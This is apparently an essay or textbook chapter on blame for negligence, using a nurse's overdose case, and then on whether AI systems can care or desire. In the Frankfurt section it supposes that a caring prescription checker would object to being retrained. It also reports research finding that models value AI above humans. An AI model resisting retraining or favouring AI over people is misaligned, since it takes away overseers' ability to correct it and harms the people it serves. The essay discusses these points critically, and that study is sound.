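If only actual results count, Ruth did nothing wrong if the drug doesn't harm the patient but acted very wrongly if he dies, even though she did the same thing in both cases. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes two senses of "wrong" to deal with this. Whether an act is objectively wrong depends on its actual effects, while whether it is subjectively wrong depends on what the agent believed, or ought to have believed, about those effects. A doctor who prescribes a drug that is very likely to kill a patient acts subjectively wrongly even if it happens to save the patient's life, and Parfit thinks we should still blame the doctor.

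The subjectively right act is the one with the highest expected value, which we find by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. If a rescuer who goes west has a one-in-four chance of saving 100 people and a three-in-four chance of saving 20, the expected number saved is 40. Going west is therefore subjectively right if the alternative is going east and saving 30 for certain.

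Inattention is a problem for this method. Ruth believed she had the right vial, and given that belief, the injection had excellent expected results. If we count only what she actually believed, she did nothing wrong, and a nurse could avoid all criticism by never looking at labels. The words "or ought to have believed" are needed to avoid this result. A consequentialist who uses them has to say how much checking Ruth ought to have done, most naturally by treating checking as an act with its own benefits and drawbacks.

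### What a second look is worth

The American judge Learned Hand set out a well-known rule for weighing precautions in the Second Circuit case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, sprung a leak and sunk. The bargee, who was employed to look after it, had been ashore since the previous day, so nobody noticed the leak in time. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for leaving it unattended.

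Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence in algebra. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss if it happens. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Strictly, P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability, because a check that would catch nothing has no value.

Let the burden of a second look on a quiet ward be 1 and the loss from an overdose be 5,000. The table adds two cases in which Ruth has a queue of forty patients. The delay places a burden of 0.2 on each of them, which brings the burden of a second look to 8.

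| Situation | Burden of a second look | Probability of harm without it | Expected loss | Is skipping it negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet ward, similar vials | 1 | 0.001 | 5 | Yes |
| Quiet ward, vials that are hard to confuse | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.25 | No |
| Forty patients waiting, similar vials | 8 | 0.001 | 5 | No |
| Forty patients waiting, and hurry doubles the risk | 8 | 0.002 | 10 | Yes |

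The phone case is easy to judge. Ruth only had to wait a little longer to read a message, and reading it made a mistake more likely. The queue case is harder because haste raises both the burden of checking and the risk of not checking. Whether she was negligent depends on which rises more, and ward staff are unlikely to have the figures to work that out.

Parfit counts ignoring small risks as a mistake in moral arithmetic, though the second row of the table may seem to justify it. It may be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but if nuclear engineers ignored such a chance for every component of every reactor on every day, a catastrophe would follow fairly soon. If each skipped check has a 0.00005 probability of leading to an overdose, 10,000 skipped checks bring 0.5 expected overdoses, and the chance of at least one is about 39 per cent.

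It doesn't follow that Ruth should have made all 10,000 checks, which would have cost 10,000 against an expected loss of 2,500. Repetition multiplies both sides of Hand's comparison. But it can change which precautions are worth taking. If the hospital could prevent these mix-ups by paying 1,000 once for caps in different colours, failing to buy them would be negligent, even though no single skipped check was. This difference between judging one omission and judging a policy matters more for AI, because a widely used AI agent could make 10,000 such choices in a day, while a nurse might take years.

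Hand also saw that precautions can be too burdensome for the person who has to take them. He wrote in *United States v. Carroll Towing* that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", since a man who lives aboard must go ashore at times. Constant vigilance would be too great a burden for a nurse too.

The 8 in the table is also open to doubt because it comes from adding up forty small delays. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that courts should instead compare burdens and losses in pairs, starting with the person who bears the highest burden and the person who bears the highest expected loss. On that approach, Ruth should look again, because the delay is a burden of 0.2 to any one waiting patient and the man about to get the injection faces an expected loss of 5.

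One of Parfit's examples suggests a reply. A thousand people each have a pint of water to share among a thousand thirsty men, so each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint. If benefits that small didn't matter, nobody would have a reason to contribute. Small delays add up in the same way. If a second look takes ten seconds, looking twice at forty vials adds almost seven minutes to the last patient's wait, which is a long time for someone in severe pain. The pairwise method can account for this only if it compares whole rounds of medicine instead of single vials.

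### Which habits of attention are good ones?

Ruth can't estimate burdens and probabilities for every vial, because the estimate would take longer than the check, so she relies on habit. Consequentialists can judge habits by their results too, since Parfit's version of the theory covers anything that can make outcomes better or worse, including desires, dispositions and even the climate. Of the habits a person could really have, the best are those that would lead to the best results.

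A human nurse who reads every label four times will make fewer mistakes but leave patients in pain for longer. So even a nurse with the best available habit of checking labels will sometimes use the wrong vial, and she will then have done something wrong because of a habit she ought to keep.

Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing. In his example, Clare can either benefit her child or give a stranger a much greater benefit. She helps her child because she loves him. As a consequentialist, she believes that she is acting wrongly. But she also believes that parents' love for their children does a great deal of good overall, so it would be wrong for her to make herself stop loving him. She therefore doesn't think she is immoral, even though she thinks her act is. It might be better if parental love switched off whenever strangers' lives were at stake, but people can't control their love that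 precisely.

With forty patients waiting, Ruth might defend herself in the same way. Perhaps her habit of reading quickly serves her patients better than any other habit she could acquire. Her position is even a little stronger than Clare's, because Clare knows she is doing what she thinks is wrong. The defence fails when Ruth reads messages on her phone while preparing drugs, because waiting for a break would do just as much good. It fails even if the message came from her son's school. She was then acting on the very motive that Clare ought to keep, but although she couldn't fine-tune her love for her son, she could easily have stopped it from distracting her from the drugs by leaving her phone in her locker and giving the school the ward's number.

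*Against Blameless Wrongdoing* (2002) disputes the separation of acts from motives that all this relies on, arguing that, for consequentialist purposes, an "act" must include all of its motives and side effects. If so, we can hardly condemn what Clare did while approving of the love that moved her. The objection seems weaker against Ruth's case, because the habit of quick reading existed long before this injection and will affect thousands of others.

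Julia Driver's *Uneasy Virtue* (2001) goes further in judging character by its results. It defines a virtue as a character trait that systematically produces good consequences, so a person with a virtue needn't have good motives or even know what she is doing. Driver argues that some virtues depend on ignorance. One is blind charity, a disposition to see people's merits and overlook their faults, as Jane Bennet does in *Pride and Prejudice*. On her account, a tendency not to notice certain things can be a good trait if overlooking them generally has better results.

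On this account, a pharmacist who despises his customers but checks every label for fear of losing his licence has a virtue, at least if his fear reliably protects them. A nurse who adores her patients but constantly mixes up their drugs has a vice. This seems right as a guide to which of them a hospital should hire, but less convincing as a judgment of their characters. The account also makes character depend on surroundings, because the same quick reading could be a virtue on a crowded ward and a vice on a quiet one. Driver can reply that we already think of courage and caution this way, since each does little good in some settings.

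### Blame as a way of changing people

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick noticed in *Methods of Ethics* that negligence is a problem for the view that people should be punished only as they deserve. By "carelessness" we usually mean a "purely negative psychological fact", meaning that the person did not make certain observations or reflections. This is involuntary at the time, so it hardly seems to deserve punishment. We might blame the person for having neglected to form careful habits, but in many cases we have no good reason to think that he neglected to form them. Sidgwick concluded that punishment in those cases can be justified only as a way to help prevent similar harm.

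Modern sceptics about negligence start from premises similar to Sidgwick's and reject blame for it, whereas Sidgwick still defended punishing it, as a deterrent. He treated responsibility in general the same way. He argued that someone who thinks every act has prior causes can still call a man responsible for a harmful act, meaning that it is right to punish him to discourage him and others from doing such things again.

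J. J. C. Smart developed this idea in a 1961 article, which *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited* (Jefferson 2019) quotes and defends in a revised form. Smart compared two boys who have not done their homework. Threats and promises can make the lazy boy do it next time, but they have no effect on Tommy, who is too stupid to do it in any case. Smart therefore thought it makes sense to hold only the lazy boy responsible. We can still say that Tommy is bad at his work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Smart treated praise and "dispraise" as grading people, which is different from blaming them.

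Smart returned to blame in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism. Smart answers an objection by A. N. Prior, based on the nursery rhyme in which a missing horseshoe nail leads to the loss of a kingdom. Prior suggested that if results are what matter, the careless blacksmith seems responsible for the whole disaster. Smart agrees that the blacksmith's action was, as things turned out, very wrong. But the blacksmith had no reason to think that a kingdom depended on one nail, and blaming him severely might make him neurotic and lead him to shoe even more horses badly.

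Prior added that the kingdom would also have survived if someone else's negligence hadn't left the army a cannon short. Smart calls the question of who was really responsible "metaphysical nonsense" and would replace it with "Whom would it be useful to blame?" After such a close battle, it would be useful to blame quite a lot of people, though none of them very much. If the general had lost the battle by getting drunk, it would be useful to blame him a great deal.

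If Ruth was looking at her phone, she is a little like the drunken general, because a sharp reprimand might well keep phones away from the drug trolley. If she had forty patients waiting, she is more like the blacksmith. Reproaching her might make her slower or teach the other nurses to hide their mistakes, and complaining to whoever decides the staffing would probably do more good. Sidgwick adds that blame is painful, so a utilitarian will avoid it where it adds little to people's happiness. He also thinks one can admire a disposition while disapproving of what it led to on a particular occasion, which fits a nurse whose speed usually helps everyone.

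So Smart's account gives the verdicts most people would give, but for different reasons. People who are angrier about the phone don't usually mean that anger would be more effective there. If Ruth were so attached to her phone that no reprimand could change her, most of them would think worse of her, but Smart would have less reason to blame her.

Mason (2015), in *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility*, thinks the account looks like a category mistake. Blaming someone aloud is an act, and its results count for or against it. But blame in the more important sense is an attitude, and attitudes resemble beliefs. A person should believe that there is a tree outside the window because the evidence supports it, whatever the benefits of believing it. Similarly, whether Ruth was responsible for the overdose does not seem to depend on what good it would do to say so. Strawson raised a related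 objection to the utilitarians of his day, that controlling behaviour is not even the right sort of basis for blame as we understand it.

Jefferson's revised theory responds to such complaints. Like Manuel Vargas, who also defends blame by its effects, Jefferson justifies the practice as a whole instead of each use of it. On this view, we are right to hold people responsible if doing so generally makes us more sensitive to moral reasons. Jefferson counts a person as a responsible agent if being held responsible can develop or maintain that sensitivity in her. This is more than training, which is why scolding a dog isn't holding it responsible. People don't have to calculate the benefits before getting angry, because the practice may work better if they simply resent bad treatment. McGeer (2014) goes further and reads Strawson as a consequentialist of this indirect kind.

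The revision is a considerable improvement. An incorrigible phone user can now be blameworthy if she is generally open to moral criticism, even though criticism of this habit never works. But the revision still has some odd results, such as Jefferson's concession that, strictly speaking, the dead are not blameworthy because they can no longer be influenced. If Ruth died before the hospital finished its inquiry, the hospital could say that she had been blameworthy but not that she is.

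### Could it be useful to blame the innocent?

Suppose nobody can find out who gave the overdose. The hospital's managers know that Ruth's colleague Paul was off duty, but also that making an example of someone would frighten the whole ward into reading labels properly. If they blame Paul, perhaps fewer patients will die. This is a serious problem for Smart in particular. If asking who is responsible is just asking whom it would be useful to blame, he can't easily say that Paul isn't responsible when blaming him would be useful.

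A utilitarian can point out that Paul and his friends know where he was. Once the truth came out, the staff would learn that being careful doesn't protect them, and they would have less reason to be careful. This is usually true, but critics can change the story so that nobody ever finds out. Paul would still have a complaint, even if the managers had calculated the consequences correctly.

Utilitarians can also judge practices rather than single acts. A practice of blaming whoever is convenient would do enormous harm, so the best practice will limit blame to people who have actually done something. This explains why hospitals should have such a rule, but not why managers who are sure they have found a harmless exception should follow it, unless they have a reason to respect the rule beyond its good effects.

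Jefferson's theory faces a slightly different version of the problem. Under it, we settle what a person did and why by looking at the past, so Paul doesn't become guilty because blaming him is useful. But some people who do cause harm can't learn from blame, and blaming them might still teach the rest of us. Jefferson lists four possible responses. We could accept that blaming such people is justified, stop counting the effects on others, require that anyone we blame be a responsible agent, or deny that others really benefit.

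Jefferson chooses the last two. The benefits to others can't override a person's right not to be blamed when she isn't blameworthy. And blaming a severely autistic teenager who lashes out under stress, for example, would teach onlookers nothing good, since it would show a lack of compassion and understanding.

The strict condition protects people like Paul, but it relies on a right that doesn't come from the usefulness of blame. Jefferson acknowledges this and points out that one can explain responsibility by its effects without being a consequentialist about everything. A consequentialist about everything can't use that answer. The claim about onlookers is empirical and could be false in some cases. So consequentialists seem able to explain very well why we have a practice of blame, but much less well why it is unfair to blame Paul.

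### How far does responsibility limit consequentialism?

Mason asks how responsibility limits what consequentialists can call right and wrong, after setting aside attempts to explain responsibility by consequences. Mason proposes a Responsibility Constraint: a theory must describe right action so that we could reasonably hold people responsible for acting rightly or wrongly. If I see through a telescope that someone is drowning in a pond miles away, no sensible theory requires me to teleport there. Physical possibility isn't enough either, because I could make all the moves that would beat the chess champion Anatoly Karpov, but I don't know which moves they are.

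The constraint is a reason to judge acts by expected results, and it also affects how we judge negligence. Mason suggests that rightness may not depend on consequences that I don't know about or can't control, because I can't be responsible for those. Read literally, this would mean that Ruth did nothing wrong in either version, since she didn't know that the dose was too high. It would be better to exclude only the consequences that a person couldn't have been expected to foresee. James Lenman, whom Mason discusses, says that we owe it to other people to be reasonably conscientious in foreseeing harm. On that reading, the overdose still counts in judging what Ruth did when the phone distracted her. It might not count in the version with the queue, if no nurse could have read forty labels properly in the time.

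Mason thinks the constraint may apply more widely than most consequentialists have supposed. In an example of Williams's, Pedro will kill twenty people unless Jim kills one of them. Mason argues that Pedro has taken over Jim's will to such an extent that Jim is not responsible for the killing. Refusing would be unreasonable, given that nineteen lives are at stake, but it would not be wrong. Consequentialists can still rank the outcomes, but they have no instruction to give Jim.

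Mason doesn't extend the argument to cases without someone like Pedro, and Ruth's managers didn't coerce her as Pedro coerced Jim. Still, they arranged things so that any choice she made would leave some patients worse off. One might say that the overdose was a bad outcome for which she bears little responsibility, rather than a wrong act for which she has an excuse. But consequentialists would then need an account of responsibility from outside their theory, and would have to address the dispute about whether people can be responsible for what they fail to notice.

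### Does an inattentive person have a maxim?

Immanuel Kant held that the moral quality of an act depends on its maxim, the principle on which the person acts. We test a maxim by asking whether we could will that everyone act on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* describes blame, on a broadly Kantian view, as a response to a person as the free chooser of what she does. This suits lies and broken promises, which people choose. Ruth, however, chose to give the prescribed dose, and her maxim, "I will give my patients what their doctors order," was a good one, but she mistakenly failed to do what it required.

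Kantians could look for a maxim behind the glance. In the phone case, it might be "I will read my messages while preparing drugs whenever I feel like it." Ruth will be a patient herself one day and can't reasonably will that her own nurses act on that maxim. In the queue case, it might be "When many people need medicine urgently, I will read each label only once", which she could perhaps accept as a patient. Onora O'Neill has argued that maxims are underlying principles that guide our more specific intentions, and that people needn't be aware of them. If so, it is more plausible that Ruth had a maxim, but it is also easy for an observer to invent one for her.

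Kant thinks that people can be blamed for some violations they commit unknowingly. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he uses "fault" for an unintentional transgression that we can still attribute to a person, and "crime" for one that the person knows to be a transgression. He also thinks that we have a duty to cultivate our sympathy, and so should not avoid sickrooms or the places where poor people live. That comes close to a duty to put ourselves where we can notice things.

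Barbara Herman adds that nobody can test a maxim without first seeing which features of a situation matter morally. She argues that people learn this in advance, through what she calls rules of moral salience. A nurse who doesn't see an unread label as a danger has a moral defect, even if all her maxims pass the test. But this doesn't explain a pure slip by a nurse who knows that labels matter. To Kantians, such a slip looks more like a failure of the body than of the will.

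### What the patient could object to

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposes that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People reject principles on their own behalf, so we compare one person's complaint with another's and do not add up many small complaints to outweigh a large one. Scanlon imagines that Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and that rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones, however many people are watching the match.

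Ruth's patient can reject a principle that lets nurses read messages while they choose his drugs, because his life is at risk and she would lose almost nothing by waiting to read them. Some of the forty patients may be in great pain or in danger, and if so, their individual complaints are serious too. The others seem like the football viewers, since each loses only a few seconds.

Contractualists disagree about when to compare the patients' complaints. Before the round, any patient might prefer quick nurses, because a shorter wait is worth a tiny risk. After the overdose, one patient has a very serious complaint and the others have minor ones. Scanlon says that we can't be expected to avoid every risk of harming others, which suggests that the most the patient can demand is a principle requiring reasonable care, with some allowance for bad conditions.

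Scanlon treats blame separately in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He argues that a person is blameworthy if her action shows something about her attitudes that damages her relations with others, and that blaming her means changing one's own attitude toward her accordingly. If Ruth took the patient's safety less seriously than a text message, the patient has reason to trust her less. If she was hurrying to help other patients, he may be angry about the hospital without having reason to think differently of her.

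### Ignorance that people bring on themselves

Aristotle discusses negligent ignorance in Book III, chapter 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observes that lawmakers punish people for ignorance itself when they think the person is responsible for it. Drunken offenders receive double penalties because they could have avoided getting drunk. Lawmakers also punish people who don't know a law they ought to know and could easily have learned, and people whose ignorance comes from carelessness, since they could have taken care.

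Aristotle then considers the reply that the offender may just be the kind of man who doesn't take care. He answers that people make themselves like this by living slackly. A man can't call back a stone he has thrown, but it was up to him to throw it. Similarly, a person may be unable to stop being careless at once, although it was once up to him not to become careless. This is an early form of tracing, applied to the formation of character, and it fits Ruth's habit of keeping her phone beside the drugs well.

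Sidgwick's point that we often have no evidence of past neglect applies here too. People acquire many of their habits as children, or from colleagues, without ever having had a chance to foresee where these would lead. Aristotle's answer works best for trained adults such as nurses, who have had plenty of warnings and years of practice.

Earlier in Book III, Aristotle says that a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm acts voluntarily, although nobody would do this for its own sake and any sensible person would do it to save the ship. Ruth gave up careful reading under similar pressure from the queue. Aristotle also says that someone who acts because of ignorance acts involuntarily only if she is sorry afterwards, so how Ruth feels when she learns of the overdose affects how he would classify what she did.

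### Attention as something owed to people

The theories so far treat attention mainly as a means of avoiding mistakes. The French philosopher Simone Weil (1909–1943) thought it had moral value of its own. In an essay on school studies, she describes attention as holding back one's own thoughts so that the mind is open to what is in front of it. She says the ability to give this kind of attention to someone who is suffering is very rare and difficult, and that love of our neighbour consists in being able to ask him what he is going through.

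Iris Murdoch took up the idea in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). A mother thinks that her son has married a common, noisy girl. She behaves beautifully towards her daughter-in-law, but suspects that she herself is being snobbish and jealous, and makes herself look again. In time she sees the girl as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch thinks that the mother has achieved something morally, even though her outward conduct hasn't changed. In her view, our choices are mostly settled before we make them, because we choose among the things that our attention has already let us see.

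This gives a new reason to object to Ruth's use of her phone, because even if she had picked the right vial, she would have been treating a sick man as something to deal with between messages. On this view, a nurse could also read every label and still fail if she never paid attention to the person she was injecting. Weil had worked in factories and wrote that their pace made it almost impossible to think, so she would hardly have been surprised that Ruth's attention suffered with forty patients waiting.

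This is incomplete as an account of negligence, though. Being absorbed in one patient's grief may cause a nurse to misread the next label. Loving attention to people is a different skill from careful attention to labels, and patients need nurses who have both.

Joan Tronto's *Moral Boundaries* (1993), a founding work of the ethics of care, includes both. Tronto identifies four elements of good care: attentiveness to needs, taking responsibility for meeting them, competence, and responsiveness to the person receiving it. Failing to notice a need is a moral failing, though Tronto recognises it is difficult to say how hard people must look. Competence matters because good intentions don't help someone who gets the wrong dose. So Ruth has failed to care for her patient in both versions, whatever she feels about him.

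Tronto also considers the people who organise care. One example in the book is a teacher whose badly funded school orders him to teach mathematics, although he doesn't know any. The school has provided a teacher but not care. A hospital that leaves one nurse with forty patients is in much the same position, and its managers may have been inattentive well before Ruth picked up the vial.

The table sets out the verdicts on Ruth's two mistakes.

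| Theory | The act | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism judged by actual results | Wrong if the patient suffers, with phone or queue | No direct verdict |
| Consequentialism judged by expected results, with the Hand formula | Negligent with the phone; depends on the figures with the queue | Criticism is fitting if she should have foreseen the risk |
| Consequentialism about habits (Parfit, Driver) | May be wrong even if it comes from the best available habit | A bad habit with the phone; possibly blameless with the queue |
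| Blame as influence (Sidgwick, Smart) | Judged separately from blame | Blame her if it will do good, which is likelier with the phone |
| Kantian ethics | Wrong if the maxim behind the glance fails the test | At fault for a bad maxim or poor moral perception; a pure slip is hard to place |
| Scanlon's contractualism | Wrong with the phone; perhaps permissible with the queue | Blameworthy if she took the patient's safety too lightly |
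| Aristotle | Due to avoidable ignorance with the phone; done under pressure with the queue | Responsible for careless habits that she let herself form |
| Weil and Murdoch | The failure comes before the act, in how she sees the patient | Falls short with the phone; the queue makes attention very hard |
| Tronto's ethics of care | Incompetent care in both versions | Inattentive with the phone; the managers share the failure with the queue |

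## Can an AI system care about anything?

Tronto treats care as work that people do well or badly. But when people say a machine didn't care, they usually mean it lacked an attitude of lasting concern. Whether a machine could have this attitude depends on what the attitude consists of, which philosophers dispute even in humans.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to check new prescriptions overnight. The agent finds a tenfold overdose and, when the prescribing doctor doesn't answer, contacts other staff one by one until somebody cancels the order. The patient's daughter might say the agent cared about her father, while a sceptic might say it only did what its training made likely. They could agree about everything the agent did and still disagree about whether it cared.

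### What caring might be

Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) identifies caring about something with desiring it intrinsically, which means wanting it at least partly for its own sake. A son who phones his mother every week because he wants her to be happy cares about her happiness, whereas one who phones only to stay in her will does not. The prescription checker would care about patients if it wanted them to be safe, and not merely as a means to something else, such as a good score. It would not need feelings, unless desire itself turns out to involve feeling.

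David Shoemaker instead identifies caring with a disposition to have certain emotions. Agnieszka Jaworska says caring consists of emotions and desires that form a consistent pattern over time. She argues that small children and some people with Alzheimer's disease can care about things even though they can't reflect much on their motives. On either account, something in the checker would have to change with how the patients fare, as a nurse's fear and relief do. If the overdose had gone through, the checker might keep returning to the case or treat later orders differently. Engineers could look for a state with those effects, but people would still disagree about whether it could count as grief if it wasn't felt.

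Other philosophers connect caring with judgment. Scanlon bases a person's quality of will on her judgments about reasons, and Chandra Sripada describes caring as a complex motivational state closely tied to judgments about what is good or worth doing. A language model can write that a patient's safety matters more than a doctor's sleep. To care in this sense, it would have to judge this to be true, and that judgment, not just the sentence, would have to lead it to call the doctor at night.

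Harry Frankfurt set a higher standard. In a 1971 article he pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may crave cigarettes and wish that he didn't. In later work, Frankfurt argued that someone who cares about a thing endorses her desire for it and wants to keep that desire. A mother who noticed that she was losing interest in her son would be alarmed and try to get it back. A checker that cared in this way would want to keep its concern for patients. It would presumably object if engineers proposed to make it indifferent to them, which would be a problem for the hospital, which wants a system it can retrain.

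A two-year-old who sobs when her brother is hurt cares about him on Jaworska's account, but probably not on Frankfurt's. Likewise, a machine that never reflects on its motives might still care about something if desire or emotion is enough for caring.

### What it would take for a machine to want something

The desire account is the easiest for a machine to satisfy, and Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) build on it in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. They argue that a profit-seeking robot taxi could be blameworthy, which the next section discusses. The argument depends on the taxi having desires, so they consider whether it has them under four theories of what a desire is.

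On the standard functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. A desire is intrinsic if it doesn't depend on a more basic one. The prescription checker seems to desire that patients be safe, since it tries the next number when nobody answers the first, but this desire may well depend on a more basic disposition to do whatever its instructions say. If the hospital changed the instructions to "approve every order" and the checker approved the overdose, it would be hard to maintain that it had wanted patients to be safe for their own sake.

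A functionalist who thinks beliefs must help produce speech might object that machines have no beliefs, and therefore no desires. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this requirement would also rule out infants, most animals and people with severe aphasia. Their example is a taxi that doesn't talk, whereas a language model produces speech of every kind. The doubt about a language model is whether its speech has a steady connection with what it does.

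Teleofunctionalists identify a desire with a state that has the proper function of causing certain behaviour. A heart has the function of pumping blood, even when it is failing, because of how hearts evolved. Machines did not evolve, but Altehenger and colleagues argue that learning or deliberate design can also give a state its function. On this view, a machine could desire something and pursue it badly. The function of a trained network's states is less clear. If a state survived training because it led to protective answers that graders liked, its function could be to protect patients or to please graders, and the training history alone may not determine which.

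The philosopher Galen Strawson identifies desires with dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure. This seems to rule out desires in machines, but Altehenger and colleagues answer that nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so nobody can be sure that machines lack them. Their answer is a reason to leave the possibility open, but not a reason to think that any existing system feels anything.

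### The reward theory and models that have stopped learning

Arpaly and Schroeder themselves hold the reward theory, on which an intrinsic desire is part of the way a creature learns. Altehenger and colleagues explain it with two dancers, Louis and Ella:

1. Louis sees Ella move her left foot forward.
2. He moves his right foot back, which is the correct step.
3. Ella smiles, and Louis sees that she is smiling.
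4. His brain responds to this perception by releasing a positive learning signal, provided that the smile was at least partly unexpected.
5. The signal strengthens the connection between seeing her step and the state that caused his own.
6. The next time a partner steps forward like that, Louis is more likely to step back.

Computer scientists often write such a signal as the reward received minus the reward expected. If a smile from Ella counts as 1 and Louis gave it a 40 per cent chance, the signal when she smiles is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Once he is certain that she will smile, the signal is zero, but he still wants her to. The desire is the lasting arrangement that makes smiles count as rewards.

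Many machines learn this way. Altehenger and colleagues describe a game-playing agent built to maximise a human player's enjoyment, which learns from the player's feedback. They say that, on the reward theory, the agent has an intrinsic desire for positive feedback. That desire differs somewhat from the designer's goal, and it suggests that the agent is not especially caring, just as a host would not be if she wanted her friends' applause more than their enjoyment.

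Altehenger and colleagues don't apply the theory to language models, so what follows extends their argument. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's internal numbers, or weights, and developers normally fix these before release. After that, the checker's weights stay the same whether the patient lives or dies. Taken strictly, the reward theory implies that the released model has no intrinsic desires, only habits from earlier learning, however persistently it telephones.

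This may be a problem for the theory. Suppose an injury permanently stopped Louis's learning signal but left everything else intact, and he went on finding clever new ways to make Ella smile. It would be strange to say he no longer wanted her to smile.

A model can adapt within a single session because everything that has happened so far stays in its input. A checker that reads that it has missed an allergy, for example, may look harder for allergies for the rest of the night. This does not by itself show that the model has a desire, since a person can also take in a correction without wanting anything new. On this theory, something in the model would count as a desire only if it responded to a certain kind of outcome by reinforcing whatever had led to it. Whether language models contain such a mechanism is an empirical question.

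One could also count the model and its training process as a single system, since companies may grade old conversations and use them to train new versions. That larger system does learn from rewards, but the desire would then belong to it and not to the agent on the ward. Language model training also differs from Louis's case because he sees the smile himself, whereas a separate grader often assesses the model's results, and the model needn't represent the rewarded outcome at all.

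### Concern that shows in the weighing of errors

In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue that a decision-maker's fairness depends on how concerned it is about the plight of people in one group relative to another, not on the outcomes each group gets. They look for this concern in how the decision-maker weighs its mistakes. That weighting determines how sure it must be before it acts, so unequal concern leads it to use different thresholds for different groups. According to Altehenger and colleagues, Babic and Johnson King think that decision-making algorithms don't make normative judgments in the usual sense but can tend to treat some things as mattering.

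A hypothetical program decides which patients get a scan for a dangerous illness. It estimates each patient's probability of being ill, p. It can make two kinds of error, missing an illness, with a loss of M, or scanning a healthy person, with a loss of U. The expected loss from not scanning is p × M, and the expected loss from scanning is (1 − p) × U. The program should scan when the first is larger, that is, when p is greater than U / (U + M). The table shows what it does with two patients, one from the north of a city and one from the south, who each have a 12 per cent chance of being ill.

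| Patient's home | Cost of a missed illness | Cost of an unneeded scan | Threshold | Expected cost of not scanning | Expected cost of scanning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 19 | 1 | 5% | 2.28 | 0.88 | Scan |
| South | 4 | 1 | 20% | 0.48 | 0.88 | No scan |

The two patients are equally likely to be ill, but the program treats a missed illness in the south as about a fifth as bad as one in the north. A southerner who learned this could complain that the program gives his life less weight. He would have no such complaint if both thresholds were 5 per cent and the program scanned more northerners only because the illness was more common in the north.

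But different thresholds don't always show unequal concern. Suppose a missed illness has a weight of 19 in both groups, but the dye used in the scan is dangerous to people with an inherited condition that is common in the south. If that raises the weight of an unneeded scan there to 4.75, the southern threshold is again 20 per cent, this time because the weights reflect a danger to southerners. A threshold also depends only on the ratio between the two weights, so a program that gave both errors a hundredth of the weight would make the same decisions until it had to weigh them against something else, such as the hospital's budget.

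It is also unclear whose concern the thresholds express. If a manager chose the 4, the indifference seems to be the manager's, and anyone following a paper flowchart with the same numbers would turn away the same patients. The proposal is more plausible for a system that learned its weighting in training without anyone choosing it.

Language models complicate this because they can take their weighting from a prompt. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) told models how many times worse a missed case was than a false alarm, then estimated the probability at which each model began to act. Of the three models they compared in detail, the most capable, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the threshold that the instructions implied. When a model follows such instructions closely, its decisions reflect the concern of whoever wrote the prompt. Finding a weighting of the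 model's own would require comparing its decisions about different groups when the prompt doesn't specify how bad each kind of error is.

### Inferring wants from behaviour

Interpretationists think that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder quote this definition from a 2025 paper by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman on what ChatGPT wants. The definition doesn't require a special inner state. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald point out that even very simple creatures could meet it without being conscious or intelligent. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

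The supposition that the prescription checker wants patients to be safe predicts the phone calls, but so do others, such as that it wants to complete its checklist. These two suppositions make different predictions about a night when every box is ticked but a patient is plainly in danger, so an interpretationist can learn very little from a single success.

Smolin and Wilder tested the part of this approach that concerns belief. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 different questions or decisions. If a model has a degree of belief about, say, whether a patient is ill, one number inferred from some of its answers should predict the others. For the most capable models, that number ranked pairs of answers correctly roughly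 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

When researchers had a model reason about a case several times and then asked it for a probability, about half of the variation in its answers depended on which piece of reasoning it had produced. Beliefs therefore belong partly to a particular run and not only to the model. The same may be true of desires, which would make it hard to say whether the model or the run cares. A hospital might start a new run for each prescription, and a concern that appeared in one four-minute run would not be lasting unless it reliably came back in every run.

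### How stable are models' preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what 23 models value by asking which outcome in a pair each model preferred. The outcomes came from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

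The larger models fitted this pattern better. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems as they get larger, including some that nobody intended, such as valuing AI systems above humans.

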